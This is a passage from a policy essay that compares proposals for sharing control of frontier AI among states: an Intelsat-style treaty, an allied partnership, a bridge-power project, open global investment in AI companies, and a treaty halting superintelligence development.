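MacAskill's plan offers the United States money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Investors would pay for 90 of the 100 shares and give the other ten away, so the United States would pay about 58% of the costs for 52% of the profits. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The United States would save about $420 billion on a run of that size, compared with paying for it alone. But private investors have paid for American frontier AI so far, so the saving matters only if costs rise above what they will pay.

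The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. In the earlier example, the United States had a 60% chance of winning all 100 units alone. Each additional unit was worth less to it than the last, with 100 units worth 10 and 52 units worth about 7.2. If it joined the project and received 52 units only if the project won, the allies would have to raise the chance of winning to about 83% to make joining worthwhile. If the allies could reduce its chance of winning alone to 40% by withholding machines, the project would need only a 55% chance. The example overstates how much the United States would give up by joining, because it would keep much more than 52% of the influence. But it suggests that the allies would be more likely to persuade the United States by threatening the chip supply than by offering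 to help.

How officials respond may depend on whether they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves very quickly by doing AI research. MacAskill thinks that sharing costs will matter relatively more if they don't. If they do, he thinks allies will be more willing to carry out extreme threats, and a deal will be more likely. However, officials who expect an explosion also have more reason to think that a small lead will win everything.

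MacAskill argues that the allies' threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under the plan. This is plausible when the treaty is signed but less so in later years, because the partners would have given up their own frontier programmes and would have less to withhold once the project had enough chips. The treaty would be temporary, with new terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States kept a similar promise to renegotiate Intelsat, but its satellites had not made it powerful enough to ignore its partners, as AGI might.

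The plan does even less for states outside the founding group. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out, despite its chip factories, to make Chinese membership more likely, though Taiwan could join later under the name Chinese Taipei. China could buy shares, but the nine founders would have at least 67% of the votes and could outvote it whenever they agreed. China would have to stop its own frontier training in return for a minority vote and some of the profits. If it refused, the race would continue, and the founders would own shares in a project that might lose.

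### An allied project without votes

The partnership of allies and companies that Belfield proposes would require less of the United States. It resembles the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies paid different amounts and got different levels of access, while the United States got the aircraft first. Belfield expects the American government to inform and consult its partners but make the decisions itself, since voting could lead to gridlock or leave it outvoted.

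In return for access, allies would bring money, chips, researchers and cheap electricity. Their involvement might also make the project less frightening to China. A president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with a jointly run AI without telling several other governments, and the partners could show China some of the safety evidence they produced for one another. Belfield ranks the partnership above both private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

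Allies would have no votes, so their influence would come mainly from the threat of leaving. That threat would weaken as the project succeeded. Its computers would be in the United States, and chipmakers might later sell their best products only to the partnership. The partnership would also absorb the remaining private and national projects, so an ally that quit would have no other project to join. Belfield considers whether the allies could threaten to start a joint project without the United States, but doubts that this would be very credible, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on American protection.

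Allies could get more by bargaining before they paid. For example, they could ask for a copy of each finished model. Belfield suggests the project might transfer these copies to licensed organisations in member countries. An ally would then control its own copy, though inspectors would still check that nobody passed it on or trained it for dangerous purposes.

### A project among other states

Outside states could also build their own AI instead of asking for a share of American AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a joint project for "bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing power but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. Members would share a few main research centres and oversee an appointed leadership, which would run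 the project without waiting for consensus on every decision.

Their case looks stronger since Washington cut off Fable and Mythos in June 2026. Seven months earlier, they had warned that countries relying on foreign models could lose access. They also argue that even partial success would be worthwhile, because members would gain trained staff, useful data and a stronger negotiating position. An ally whose own system would be worth almost nothing, as in the earlier example, has no bargaining power, but several allies together might build a system good enough to make Washington offer guarantees.

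The obvious difficulty is scale. In the data that Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the rest of the G7 had 79,000. They point to five planned European centres with at least 100,000 chips each, and hope that better methods will make up for some of the remaining gap. But they project that one leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, about as much as all the EU commitments they count. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this is less encouraging than it sounds because it includes people who have already moved to American companies.

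Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) accepts that a country needs its own frontier AI if such AI is decisive and the United States is unreliable. But Leicht thinks middle powers, after years of failing to get close to the frontier, are not set up to compete there at all. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests a cheaper bet on neglected methods, such as AI for robots, which could succeed if present methods reach their limits. If present methods keep improving, the club's members would have a useful robotics industry but would still depend on the United States for general-purpose models.

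Washington could obstruct the bridge powers' project, even though the project would not need its acceptance. Abecassis and colleagues assume that members can keep buying advanced chips, many of which American companies sell. The United States might tolerate a project that bought American chips and stayed a year behind the frontier. If the project began to catch up, Washington would be much more tempted to impose export controls, although the Dutch could respond by withholding chipmaking machines.

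So far, middle powers have agreed on much less than a joint budget. In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes their statement as "just a call to action" and notes that Britain did not sign it.

### Selling shares to the world

Under "open global investment", foreigners would gain a stake in AGI by buying shares in AI companies rather than through a treaty. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) presents this as an option worth comparing with others, without being confident that it is the best, and notes that the present system already partly resembles it. Governments, pension funds and individuals anywhere, including China, could own part of whichever companies built AGI. The American government could still ban dangerous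 products, but would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares.

The United States would need to give up very little. Investors would pay for the project, and the United States would receive most of the corporate tax. Companies and courts already know how shareholding works, so governments would not have to invent a new international body. Rich and influential Americans would also own shares and would have a personal reason to oppose a government that tried to seize the company.

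The problem for outside states is that a share of the profits need not bring an equal share of the votes. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and some carry 1,000. If a company issued 999 one-vote shares and a single 1,000-vote share, the owner of that single share would receive a thousandth of the profits but could outvote everyone else combined. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread as well as profits, and suggests reserving some of the shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI.

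A foreign government with many shareholder votes still could not overrule American law. The June order against Anthropic took effect regardless of what its shareholders wanted, and would have done so even if France had owned a fifth of the company. Bostrom acknowledges that Washington might restrict sales abroad, and that China would therefore probably keep its own projects. A larger American lead would make the company more valuable and more tempting to seize. American shareholders might prevent a seizure, but they would have less reason to object if the government left their profits alone and only ignored foreign votes.

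Bostrom also suggests giving several countries keys that keep the data centres running. With nine countries, for instance, the data centres could run as long as four sent regular approval, so they would stop only if six refused. This would give other countries a real say, but it relies on the same kind of switch that MacAskill expects the United States might reject.

### Agreeing not to build it

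The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction and wants governments to stop anyone from building it. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. States could keep using existing models.

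The treaty would give China more control over American AI than any of the other designs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. The two countries would also form a council that decided by consensus. France would have no comparable veto unless both countries agreed to admit it to the council, although the treaty would bind French companies too.

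States would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored building. Sixteen chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a hidden cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer would need only 10²² operations to do what takes 10²⁴ today. The treaty would therefore also ban much of the research into better algorithms, though research is harder to monitor than chips.

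Proponents of a joint halt argue that even a 10% risk of extinction would be far greater than the risks governments accept from nuclear power. They reject a halt by the United States alone because Chinese companies would soon catch up. A joint halt is the only one of these designs meant to keep the American lead from growing. The institute counts the loss of that lead among the treaty's drawbacks, but the loss might be slow at first, because the United States could keep running models it had already trained while China could not legally train a model on the same scale.

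As with other agreements based on a shared danger, Washington would sign only if it feared superintelligence more than it valued being first. The institute concedes that the political will does not exist, so it proposes starting with smaller steps to build confidence. A signatory that changed its mind would also still have its chips. The institute would let states keep them so that people could use today's AI, and accepts that this could shorten the time between a violation and a dangerous model.

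### The price of a veto

| Design | Would the United States do better than alone? | What say would outside states get? | What if the American lead grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Probably, if allies could credibly withhold supplies | Any four of the other founders could block major decisions | The veto would depend on switches and divided keys |
| Allied partnership | Yes, if costs outgrew private funding | Consultation | Allies would lose the option of leaving |
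| Bridge-power project | It would not join, and would lose some influence | Full control of their own AI, none over American AI | Members might fall behind but would keep what they had built |
| Open global investment | Yes | Shareholders' votes, subject to American law | Washington would be more tempted to ignore foreign votes |
| Superintelligence treaty | Only if it feared the technology more than it valued the lead | China would get a veto, most others very little | The treaty would stop this for as long as it held |

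The designs that best protect American income and freedom of action share the least control. Open global investment and the allied partnership would be the easiest for Washington to accept, but they would leave it free to overrule everyone else. The treaty, which would give China a firm veto, would be the hardest to accept. MacAskill's plan falls between them and involves the same trade-off. Removing the founders' condition and the switches would make it easier for Washington to accept, but the allies would then own shares in a project they could not restrain.

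The United States also has an alternative that would require it to give up less than any of these. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, it is offering other countries help with buying American AI, including loans, technical volunteers and a role for their own leading companies, but none of this gives them a vote. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that the State Department now also wants members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply group, to stay out of rival initiatives. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and, within weeks, also became a founding member of China's new World AI Cooperation Organisation. If more countries with important minerals or factories did this, Washington might have to improve its offer, but it could offer cheaper chips before it offered any votes.

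A veto may be easier to obtain if it covers something that matters much more to outsiders than to the United States. Allies would gain a great deal if they could stop anyone from training an AI to be loyal to a single president. Most Americans would lose nothing by this, and Congress might welcome it. The United States would give up much more by accepting a veto over military operations. The best argument for MacAskill's plan is that it gives allies power over a few decisions that matter much more to them than to the United States, and leaves most others to Washington. But a president would have to sign the treaty, and a president who wanted a personally loyal AI would have the most reason to refuse.
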